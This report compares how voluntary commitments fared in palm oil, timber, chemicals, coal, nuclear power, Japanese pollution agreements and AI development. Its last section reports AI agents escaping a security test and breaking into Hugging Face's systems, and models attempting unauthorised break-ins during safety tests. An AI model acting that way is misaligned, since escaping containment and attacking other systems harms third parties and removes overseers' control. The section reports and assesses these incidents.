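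In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017) tested what certification achieved in Indonesia, the largest producer of palm oil. They used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 for 2,331 plantations, of which 163 were certified or about to be. They matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time.

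Certification reduced the rate of forest loss by a third, from an estimated 9.8% a year to 6.6%. The estimated reduction for primary forest was similar, at 36%, but just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The main result held under most of the alternative methods that Carlson and colleagues tried, but disappeared when they counted areas with thinner tree cover as forest.

A one-third reduction amounted to very little forest, because certified plantations had so little left.

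| | Certified plantations | Uncertified plantations |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of land under forest in 2000** | 12% | 36% |
| **Share planted with oil palm in 2000** | 40% | 6.5% |
| **Share of the 2000 forest lost by 2015** | 84% | 38% |
| **Forest left in 2015 (square kilometres)** | 330 | about 38,000 |

By 2015 certified plantations held less than 1% of the remaining forest on Indonesian oil palm plantations. Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification had saved 21 square kilometres of forest by then. The soy pact saved an estimated 18,000 square kilometres over ten years, before allowing for leakage within Brazil.

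About 97% of the loss behind the 84% in the table came before growers applied for certification, so the figure does not mean that certification led them to clear more. It does show which plantations joined. No plantation that started planting after 2008 had been certified by March 2017. Growers who had finished clearing could meet the standard cheaply, much as a company with good environmental management might seek an ISO 14001 certificate to get credit for it.

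The programme may also have encouraged some clearing before plantations were certified. In 2010 the RSPO introduced a procedure that penalised growers for developing land without first assessing its conservation value. Carlson and colleagues point out that a grower who planned to seek certification had a reason to clear forest before then. They treated heavy clearing before certification as a difference in who joined, not as an effect of the programme. Certified plantations lost roughly 1,600 square kilometres of forest in those earlier years. If growers cleared even 2% of that because they expected to seek certification, the programme caused more forest loss than it later prevented.

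Carlson and colleagues found no evidence that certification slowed the clearing of forest on peat, which releases a great deal of carbon when drained and burned. Fires seemed to become rarer after certification, but trends on certified and uncertified plantations had differed before then, so the researchers did not attribute the decline to certification. Their satellite data showed 1,810 fires on certified plantations after the certification process had begun.

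Leakage reduces the benefit further. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* cites earlier research finding that clearing outside the state's official forest area offset the reductions from certification. The RSPO did not adopt strong rules against deforestation until late 2018, after the period covered by Carlson and colleagues' data, so a newer study might find a larger effect on the plantations themselves.

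The same study of company promises reports that compliance was high but deforestation was no lower than it would have been without the promises, so they had no "additionality". An auditor who checked only compliance would count them as a success.

### Certified timber

Certification may do more for timber than for palm oil, because a certified logging area is likely to contain much more forest than a certified palm plantation. A logging company needs trees to keep growing on its land, while a palm grower replaces the forest with a crop. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) used village data to compare logging areas certified by the Forest Stewardship Council with uncertified ones in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points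 between 2000 and 2008, and the incidence of air pollution by 31%.

Certification had no significant effect on fires or on the area of undisturbed interior forest, and the area of small gaps in the forest grew by an average of 4 square kilometres. Loggers may have kept more land under trees while opening more holes in the canopy. That would increase the total area of forest but might not help animals that live deep in the forest.

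Miteva and colleagues matched certified areas with similar uncertified ones and used a triple-difference method, as Heilmayr and colleagues did for soy. Selection could still bias the result. A company that intended to log the same land for decades had more reason to get certified and to protect its trees, and village data can't fully capture such plans. The study also covers one region, where uncertified logging areas were losing forest. Certification could not have had as large an effect in a place with little deforestation.

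### Promises for 2020

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large retailers and manufacturers, pledged to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. "Net" means that newly planted forest can offset cleared forest. Carlson and colleagues report that by 2017 almost 400 companies in the palm oil, soy, timber and cattle sectors had made their own public commitments to more sustainable sourcing.

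The world did not come close to the goal. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) cites United Nations figures showing a net loss of 3.6 million hectares of forest a year between 2010 and 2020, and of more than 5 million a year since. It also cites research showing that production of seven commodities, including beef, soy, palm oil and wood, caused more than 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020, the last years before the deadline.

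These totals include clearing by firms that made no commitments, so they don't show that every company failed. But the Forum's pledge was about deforestation itself, and it failed by that measure.

Many promises were also weaker than they sounded. More than 55% of the sourcing commitments that Carlson and colleagues describe relied on certification, but until late 2018 a palm grower could clear logged forest and still be certified. A company could therefore buy only certified oil and still be buying from deforested land. In Mongabay's *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017), Carlson called the certification standard, as then written, insufficient for zero-deforestation commitments, though she did not think companies should abandon it.

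Growers that joined the RSPO set their own timetables for certifying their plantations, with no fixed deadline, and reported their progress. Of the 59 member companies in Carlson and colleagues' data, 34 had certified at least one plantation in Indonesia by early 2017, and 25 had certified none there.

In 2021, more than 100 countries that together had 85% of the world's forests promised to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030, according to the University of Cambridge.

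### From promise to law in the European Union

The European Union's Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, turned a version of these promises into law. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies may not sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, if they come from land cleared after 31 December 2020, even if local law allowed the clearing. The goods must also be legal in the country that produced them. Brazilian soy farmers had the same complaint about the soy pact, whose cut-off also applied to legally cleared land.

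Before putting goods on the market, a company must file a statement that it has checked them. Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR* explains that the checks include collecting the coordinates of every plot of land where the goods were produced. For the animal that lived on three ranches, the company should have to collect coordinates for all three, which would close the gap left by the 2009 agreements.

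Breaking the law also costs a company more than breaking a voluntary commitment. Each country sets its own penalties, but the maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the EU, and authorities can confiscate goods. Ireland's draft law would also allow up to three years in prison for serious offences, according to Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). Companies in the European market can no longer lawfully free ride on rivals that follow the rules.

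The law can do little about goods sold elsewhere. A meatpacker could send beef from cattle raised on old pasture to Europe and sell the rest in Brazil or China, and total clearing might hardly change. The Commission expects the law to prevent 208,000 hectares of deforestation a year, which is only about 5% of the clearing it attributes to the seven commodities.

Some governments have responded to the law even before it applies. The Commission cites a count of more than 60 initiatives linked to compliance in at least 25 producer countries. Ghana, for example, has mapped thousands of cocoa farms and linked them to export records. This is what one would expect from a credible threat of regulation. However, mapping farms does not by itself protect forests, and the Commission has an interest in presenting its law as a success.

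Companies were originally supposed to comply from the end of 2024, but the EU postponed the date by a year in December 2024 and by another year in December 2025. The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year* reports that officials blamed computer systems that could not yet handle the data, and that trading partners, industry groups and small farmers had also objected to the rules. With the second delay, the EU also simplified paperwork for small producers and for companies further down the supply chain. In its May 2026 review, the Commission estimated that its changes since 2023 would cut annual compliance costs by about 75%, and declined to propose more amendments to the main text. The law firm Hogan Lovells read this as a sign that there would be no third extension.

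The Commission did change the list of products, removing cattle hides in September 2026. Leather therefore need not be traceable to the land, even though beef from the same animal must be. Leather companies had been among the targets of the 2009 campaign that led to the cattle agreements. The Commission also added soluble coffee and some palm oil products, which the rules will cover from 30 December 2027, according to tv3.lt's *Pirkėjams*.

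In early December 2026, the regulation was still due to take effect on 30 December for large and medium-sized companies and on 30 June 2027 for most small firms. Irish customs officials had begun writing to importers about what they would have to file.

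## Case histories from chemicals, coal, nuclear power and Japanese cities

If a company's internal documents become public, a case history can show what its managers knew and whether they expected anyone to find out. It can also show the order of events, such as whether a firm changed its practices before or after an inspector visited. Comparisons of members and non-members rarely show either.

Researchers choose cases because something striking happened, so cases are a poor guide to how often it happens. Suppose 50 companies discover that they are polluting their neighbours' water, and 45 quietly fix the problem while five hide it. If a lawsuit exposes one of the five, historians will write about that company, and few people will hear about the 45. Successes also mislead, because an industry often reforms just after its worst year, and the following years might have been better even without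 the reform.

Of the four cases below, DuPont's use of the chemical PFOA and the cleanup of American coal mines usually count as failures, while American nuclear power and the pollution agreements of Japanese cities usually count as successes.

### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFOA

PFOA is a PFAS chemical that doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. DuPont began using it in 1951 to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and local landfills. Lawsuits later made thousands of internal documents public. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026; first circulated in 2017) uses these documents to work out what DuPont's executives knew and whether polluting made financial sense for the company.

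By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1970 its scientists recognised that the chemical was highly toxic when inhaled, and in 1978 a company doctor noted signs of liver trouble in workers' blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that rat fetuses had developed eye and nostril defects after their mothers were exposed. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant. Two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but DuPont had described a rate of 20% as alarming in its own monitoring guidelines. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the public authorities or the plant's neighbours.

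In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and laboratory tests found PFOA in it. That May the heads of nine business units met at headquarters to decide whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it with equipment to reduce emissions, or keep using it without the equipment. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to continue without the equipment. DuPont went on to more than double production.

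The documents do not prove that the executives knowingly chose to harm people. According to a memo about the meeting, those present agreed that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. But the memo left out important findings by the company's own scientists, and it discussed safe exposure for workers but set no safe level for people living nearby. Later decisions are harder to excuse. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

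3M also had early warnings. In 1978 it ended a study of a closely related chemical, PFOS, after 20 days because all the exposed monkeys had died. In 1986 it told DuPont to burn its PFOA waste or send it to a commercial landfill, neither of which DuPont was doing. In 1998 3M reported to the EPA that it had found PFOS in the blood of the general population. It announced in 2000 that it would phase out this family of chemicals, and DuPont then began making PFOA itself.

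The public learned about the pollution because of a farming family, the Tennants, whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of company documents. A second lawsuit, on behalf of about 70,000 people who drank the local water, led to an independent scientific panel, which in 2012 linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had stopped using the chemical by 2013.

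Shapira and Zingales take much of this chronology from a book by Bilott, who was not neutral. But many of the underlying memos are public, so others can check the chronology against them.

### Whether the pollution paid

To judge the 1984 decision, Shapira and Zingales convert later sums to 1984 values. A dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984, because five cents invested at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term government debt, would have grown to more than a dollar by 2017.

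| | Estimated value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| **DuPont's profits from using PFOA** | $1.1 billion |
| **Harm to neighbours' health** | $369 million |
| **Cost of an incinerator to destroy the waste** | $18.8 million |
| **Penalties and settlements up to 2017** | about $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only the six conditions among the 70,000 people nearest the plant, and leaves out damage to the environment and the suffering of people who survived. Even so, it is almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator. The best choice for society was to keep making Teflon and burn the waste.

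DuPont's shareholders would have paid for the incinerator, but not directly for their neighbours' illnesses. For them, the expected cost of polluting was the $100 million penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Polluting was cheaper than building the incinerator if that chance was 10% (an expected penalty of $10 million), but more expensive if it was 30% ($30 million). The two costs were equal at about 19%. Giving up PFOA altogether would have been a bad decision for shareholders even if the penalty had been certain, because it would have meant losing $1.1 billion in profits to avoid $100 million in penalties.

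The delay greatly reduced the value of DuPont's payments. The largest, $670 million in 2017 to settle about 3,500 claims, was worth about $31 million when discounted to 1984. EPA's $16.5 million penalty in 2005, for failing to disclose what the company knew, was worth about $2 million. West Virginia fined DuPont $200,000 in 1997.

Shapira and Zingales argue that executives in 1984 would have put the chance of punishment below 19%, because punishment depended on four unlikely events. Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies, took the case because of a family connection. DuPont's managers and lawyers wrote frank emails before they realised that a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And Bilott's team spent settlement money on an unprecedented study of local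 people's health instead of sharing it out. If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This argument is weaker than the rest of the study. It gives the odds of only one route to punishment, and there may have been others, such as a leak, a curious scientist or a different lawsuit. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a 26% chance that at least one led to punishment. The better evidence is how little EPA knew at the time. In 1991 it offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for risks they had failed to report, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. An executive in 1984 could see that companies were withholding reports and going unpunished.

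The 19% figure also depends on the unusually high interest rates of 1984. If the payments up to 2017 are discounted at 6% a year instead of 9.8%, they would have been worth about $240 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have been about 10% (if the incinerator ran until DuPont stopped using PFOA). Payments have continued since 2017, and in 2023 DuPont's successor companies agreed to pay American water suppliers about $1.2 billion, while 3M agreed to pay them more than $10 billion. At 9.8%, though, the $1.2 billion adds only about $31 million to the penalties as seen from 1984 and lowers the break-even chance to about 14%. These changes make the decision look less safe for shareholders, but they don't show that it was irrational.

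### Why the law and DuPont's reputation did not prevent it

DuPont helped shape the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which exempted chemicals already in use, including PFOA, from testing unless EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. Most of that evidence was in the companies' own files. The law required them to report it, but a company could decide that a risk it had found was not "substantial".

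DuPont also made its own reports hard to use. It referred to PFOA by several names. It had set a safe limit for the public of one part per billion, but raised the limit to 150 when tests near the plant found more than one. It switched to an outside laboratory whose results were about half as high. The West Virginia official who signed an early agreement with DuPont then went to work for the consultants DuPont had hired to carry it out.

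DuPont had more reason than most companies to protect its industry's reputation, as King and Lenox suggested. But a good reputation can also make people less suspicious. Shapira and Zingales point out that DuPont's chief executive for most of the 2000s wrote a well-received book on sustainable business, and that other large companies later cited his commitment to sustainability when they appointed him chairman.

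The people running DuPont in 1984 had little reason to fear for their careers. By 2003, when the national press began to cover PFOA seriously, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage that blamed the other ten. Local people who complained fared worse. Fellow church members shunned the Tennants because DuPont was the area's largest employer.

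Raising the penalty for pollution may not solve this problem, because a larger penalty also gives a company more reason to hide the evidence. Shapira and Zingales therefore put more weight on getting information out. They propose, among other things, a legal mechanism that would encourage insiders to expose environmental violations.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont as an extreme case, because a rich, respected company with a long-term outlook seemed one of the least likely to do this. The case proves that such a company can do it, but not that most chemical companies did.

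### Coal companies that guaranteed their own cleanup

Coal mining damages land in plain view, so regulators did not face the secrecy that surrounded PFOA. They had to make sure the mining company would still have money to repair the land when the coal ran out.

Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine, usually by returning it to roughly its original shape and replanting it. Before it starts digging, a company must provide a financial guarantee large enough for the government to do the work if the company doesn't. Most companies pay a surety, a firm similar to an insurer, to promise to cover the cost. Others hand over collateral, such as cash or a claim on property. But the law also lets states accept a "self-bond", which is the company's own promise to pay.

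To self-bond, a company must have a history of solvency. It must also have a credit rating of at least A, a net worth of at least $10 million or at least $20 million in fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country. When federal officials approved these rules in 1983, they reasoned that some coal companies were very unlikely to go bankrupt. Self-bonding saved those companies the cost of a surety, and officials hoped the simple tests would spare regulators from hiring financial experts.

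A self-bond loses its value just when the government needs it. A company with a tangible net worth of $1 billion can have at most $250 million in self-bonds. If it has reached that limit when coal prices collapse, and its net worth falls to $400 million, the limit drops to $100 million. The company must then find $150 million in other guarantees when it has little cash and sureties are least willing to help. If the regulator insists, the company may fail, and then the land will be restored only if the public pays.

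This nearly happened in 2015 and 2016, when three of the country's largest coal companies (Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy) filed for bankruptcy while holding about $2 billion in self-bonds. According to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), Wyoming decided in 2015 that one of them had stopped meeting the financial tests, and ordered it to provide another kind of guarantee in place of its self-bond, which was worth $411 million. The company went bankrupt without doing so. Wyoming let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, because officials thought the company was more likely to pay for restoration if it kept operating. In return, the state got a high-priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, if the company was broken up.

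The company did replace the self-bond, about 17 months after the order. By October 2017 the Department of the Interior reported that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. The bankruptcies exposed taxpayers to a large risk but did not leave them with a $2 billion bill. Wyoming's gamble may even have been the best option it had left by 2015, but the state had earlier made the mistake of accepting a guarantee that was too risky to enforce.

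Regulators also lacked information. A company applying for a self-bond didn't have to report its parent company's finances, even though the parent could drain the applicant's assets. And a state might not know how much the company had already self-bonded in other states, so a firm could stay below the 25% limit in each of three states while exceeding it in total. GAO based its account on interviews with 13 federal, state, industry and environmental bodies, so it is better evidence that these problems could occur than of how often they did.

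In 2017 regulators held $10.2 billion in guarantees for coal mines, including $1.2 billion in self-bonds. Wyoming held $426 million of these, Texas $250 million and North Dakota $211 million.

GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding. It noted that the federal government had stopped accepting self-bonds for gold, copper and other metal mines in 2001, after similar bankruptcies. Of the mining and energy industries GAO had reviewed, coal was the only one in which federal rules still allowed self-bonds.

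Outside guarantees can also be too small. Between July 2007 and June 2016, coal companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees of all kinds because they had not restored their land. The money covered the cost in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. In the rest, officials did not yet know whether it would be enough. A guarantee can fall short because a company dug up more land than it had planned or because the mine polluted water in a way nobody had predicted. Abolishing self-bonds would not correct these underestimates.

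The federal Office of Surface Mining, which oversees state regulators, can push them to require larger guarantees. In 2012 it found that Kentucky's guarantees were still too low and began to take over that part of the state's programme, and Kentucky raised its minimum. In 2016 the office advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds until the coal market recovered. It withdrew that advice after President Trump ordered a review of policies that might burden energy production.

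Federal law still lets states decide whether to accept self-bonds. Virginia had stopped accepting new ones by 2018 because of the risk to taxpayers. In February 2026 GAO reported that Congress had not acted on its advice and that a 2024 bill to end self-bonding had not become law. PolicyRisk's *Coal Cleanup Taxpayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026) describes another House bill that would ban self-bonds and make companies replace existing ones.

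Federal oversight has meanwhile weakened. National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026) explains that, since March 2026, federal officials must notify a state of an alleged violation and give it a chance to correct the problem, and can no longer use these notices to challenge general weaknesses in the state's programme. The Office of Surface Mining argued that the old rules had created paperwork without clearly improving enforcement. Three environmental groups sued in April to restore the previous rules, according to National Law Review's *Coal Mine Federal Oversight Rules Challenged in Litigation (Again)* (2026).

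GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (November 2026) found that more than half of over 5,000 coal permits had produced no coal since 2000, and that companies had not restored hundreds of these sites. The Office of Surface Mining had no data on how long restoration takes, and its staff had fallen from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. Self-bonds are a small part of this problem, but a mine that has stopped producing earns no money toward the restoration its owner promised to pay for.

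### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Few people were exposed to much radiation, but the accident turned opinion across the country against nuclear power. Other power companies realised that one badly run plant could lead the public or the government to close every nuclear plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is a history of what they did next.

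That December the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends a team to each plant every couple of years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. The team watches people work for about two weeks, reports the weaknesses it finds and gives the plant a rating.

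INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but its president has read them out to a meeting of the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant came last was there with the other executives whose businesses that plant put at risk. King and Lenox's idea that shame can replace formal penalties fits INPO better than Responsible Care, whose members assessed themselves.

Besides shame, the companies face financial pressure from an insurer they jointly own, which covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can more than offset this if they monitor their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. He expects this to work best for rare,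 catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers, because the market does little to prevent those. Nuclear accidents fit that description well. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the argument, but he also describes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to compete for customers or helped customers hide information.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of what INPO could do without the government. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management, and by early 1988 its chief executive and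 its president were leaving. The plant did not restart until 1989.

INPO identified the problem early and helped to remove the people responsible, but its criticism had achieved little while the plant was running. The company changed its leaders only after the regulator had closed the plant, when each day's delay was costing it money. Rees also thought that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, in which persuasion works because the regulator can resort to harsher measures.

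The industry's safety record improved greatly after INPO began. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Operators must report these shutdowns to the regulator, so the evidence of improvement doesn't depend on INPO's opinion of its own members.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the regulator imposed many new requirements on equipment, training and emergency planning. Operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. Unplanned shutdowns also cost companies money, so they had a reason to prevent them with or without INPO. Since every company joined at once, there are no American non-members to compare them with.

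INPO probably deserves some of the credit. It spread the lessons of small failures from one plant to the others, and its members had a strong interest in learning them. But its inspections could miss serious danger. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

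### Pollution agreements in Japanese cities

INPO's members agreed to inspections because they feared one another's accidents. Japanese companies made promises to local governments, which often wanted to control pollution before they had the legal power to do it.

In 1964 an electricity company planned to build a coal-fired power station on reclaimed land in Yokohama. Local residents were worried about smoke, and the city could not impose emission limits on its own because national officials regulated power stations. But the company needed the city's cooperation to get the site. The city used this to negotiate an agreement that the company would control its smoke and dust more tightly than national law required.

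Other cities copied Yokohama, and local governments eventually signed tens of thousands of these agreements. A city could ask for cleaner fuel, dust collectors, taller chimneys or a limit on total emissions. It could also ask for the right to inspect the plant, and sometimes for a promise to cut production or compensate residents if pollution rose too high. Unlike Responsible Care's terms, these were often specific enough for an inspector to check.

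Lawyers disagreed about whether a court would enforce every agreement, but cities had other ways to put pressure on companies. A company that broke its word might need the same city's help with land, roads or water a few years later, and would face angry residents in the meantime. A city had the most leverage before the company built its plant, when the company could still lose the site. A city with few other employers had less leverage, like the West Virginia towns that depended on DuPont.

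Sulphur pollution in Japanese cities fell steeply from the late 1960s. The agreements may have contributed, but many other things changed in the same years. The national government passed an air pollution law in 1968 and many stricter laws in 1970. Pollution victims won several major lawsuits, and from the mid-1970s companies paid a charge on their sulphur emissions to fund compensation for people with pollution-related illnesses. Power stations also switched to cleaner fuels. Agreements were so common in industrial areas that researchers have few similar plants without one to use as a comparison.

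*Japanese Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2002), by Eric Welch and Akira Hibiki, examines why some agreements were more effective than others. It emphasises bargaining power and reciprocity, meaning that each side had something to offer the other and they expected to deal with each other again. This fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a company offers more when the alternative is worse for it. The paper does not show how much pollution the agreements prevented compared with the laws that followed.

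Timing does count in the agreements' favour, because Yokohama secured its first one four years before the national air pollution law. The company's promise therefore did not merely repeat an existing legal duty. The early agreements may also have helped the later laws by showing that companies could afford cleaner plants. That would be the opposite of pre-emption, in which firms volunteer to prevent a law.

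### Who knew, who could punish and who bore the loss

| | Who knew about the problem | Who could punish the firm | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PFOA** | DuPont and 3M | Courts and regulators, but only decades later | Workers and neighbours, then later shareholders |
| **Coal self-bonds** | The companies, and regulators in part | State regulators, at the risk of bankrupting the firm | Taxpayers and people near the mines |
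| **Nuclear power** | INPO, other operators and the federal regulator | The regulator, the insurer and other operators | Neighbours and the whole industry |
| **Japanese agreements** | The company, and the city if it could inspect | The city and residents, later courts and national officials | Residents |

PFOA is the clearest case of a company keeping outsiders ignorant. American courts could impose large penalties, and eventually did, but they could not act on evidence that DuPont kept in its files. At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors knew for years that the nuclear plant was badly run, but it took an order from the regulator to change it. Outsiders who know about a problem therefore still need the backing of a penalty that the firm takes seriously.

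By 2015 Wyoming had the information and legal power to act, but it could not use them because closing the mine would have destroyed the income that was supposed to pay for the cleanup. A coal company in that position can safely doubt the threat of closure, even when its breach is very large. A surety bond avoids this problem because the surety can pay for the cleanup even if the mining company has no money.

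An accident at one nuclear company could put its rivals out of business too, so the companies had a reason to inspect one another honestly. Competitors in most industries have no such reason. DuPont's rivals lost little while its neighbours drank contaminated water, because nobody outside the company knew about it.

Who bears the loss matters less if the people at risk have a representative who can bargain for them. Yokohama's residents did not own the power station, but their city could cause problems for the company before the station was built. DuPont's neighbours were worse off. Their local regulator knew almost nothing about PFOA, and by the time residents learned it was in their water, many had been drinking it for decades.

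## How AI developers have kept their own commitments

Researchers could test promises about toxic chemicals and soy because they had years of data from the TRI and satellites. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI risks, but outsiders can compare what AI companies promised with what they have published and, since the summer of 2026, with what they did when keeping a promise became expensive.

### The promises

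In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, label AI-generated sound and images, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the White House created no way to monitor compliance.

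At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own limits, as members of Responsible Care did.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. At that level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

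### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check on the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

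OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off, compared with more than 15 months for the others.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The study also gives this as 23%, but the individual scores it describes average 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them barely develop their own models, so they had little to protect, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe. The average for labelling sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce either. Most of those received full marks because they had nothing to label. The other eight companies averaged 84%.

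The totals also count every indicator equally. A company that met all of them except the three on model weights would score 90%, even if a thief could easily copy its most dangerous model. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

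The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, scored 74% on average, while the other ten companies scored 41%. This looks better than the record of Responsible Care, which attracted dirtier firms. But the Forum's members include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write safety reports and would probably have scored well without joining.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero on a commitment may have kept it without saying so. They also could not tell what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which a company selling a model would want to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, which has less obvious commercial value.

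For a later scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices in general. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+. The grades depend on the panel's judgement, and the institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, but the ranking was similar to the earlier scorecard's, with Anthropic and OpenAI near the top.

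### OpenAI's pauses

Published documents can't show whether a company will keep a promise that costs it money. OpenAI had to decide whether to keep such a promise in July 2026, after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then allowed the runs to resume case by case.

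On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the US government that it would delay the release, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

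News of a wider pause came eleven days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

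OpenAI said it paused because its monitoring, security and alignment work (making models behave as intended) had to stay ahead of the models' abilities. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was narrower than the word suggests.

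The pause is evidence that a framework can affect conduct, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. How much the framework contributed is less clear. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and a developer with no framework might also have paused to limit its legal risk. OpenAI also made every judgement itself. It decided that Astra might be Critical, chose the safeguards, and announced 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical but the safeguards were good enough for release.

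OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. In a test modelled on the July attack, OpenAI found that its previous leading model, without the usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct because the tests were different, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's tests would have had a more favourable view of Astra.

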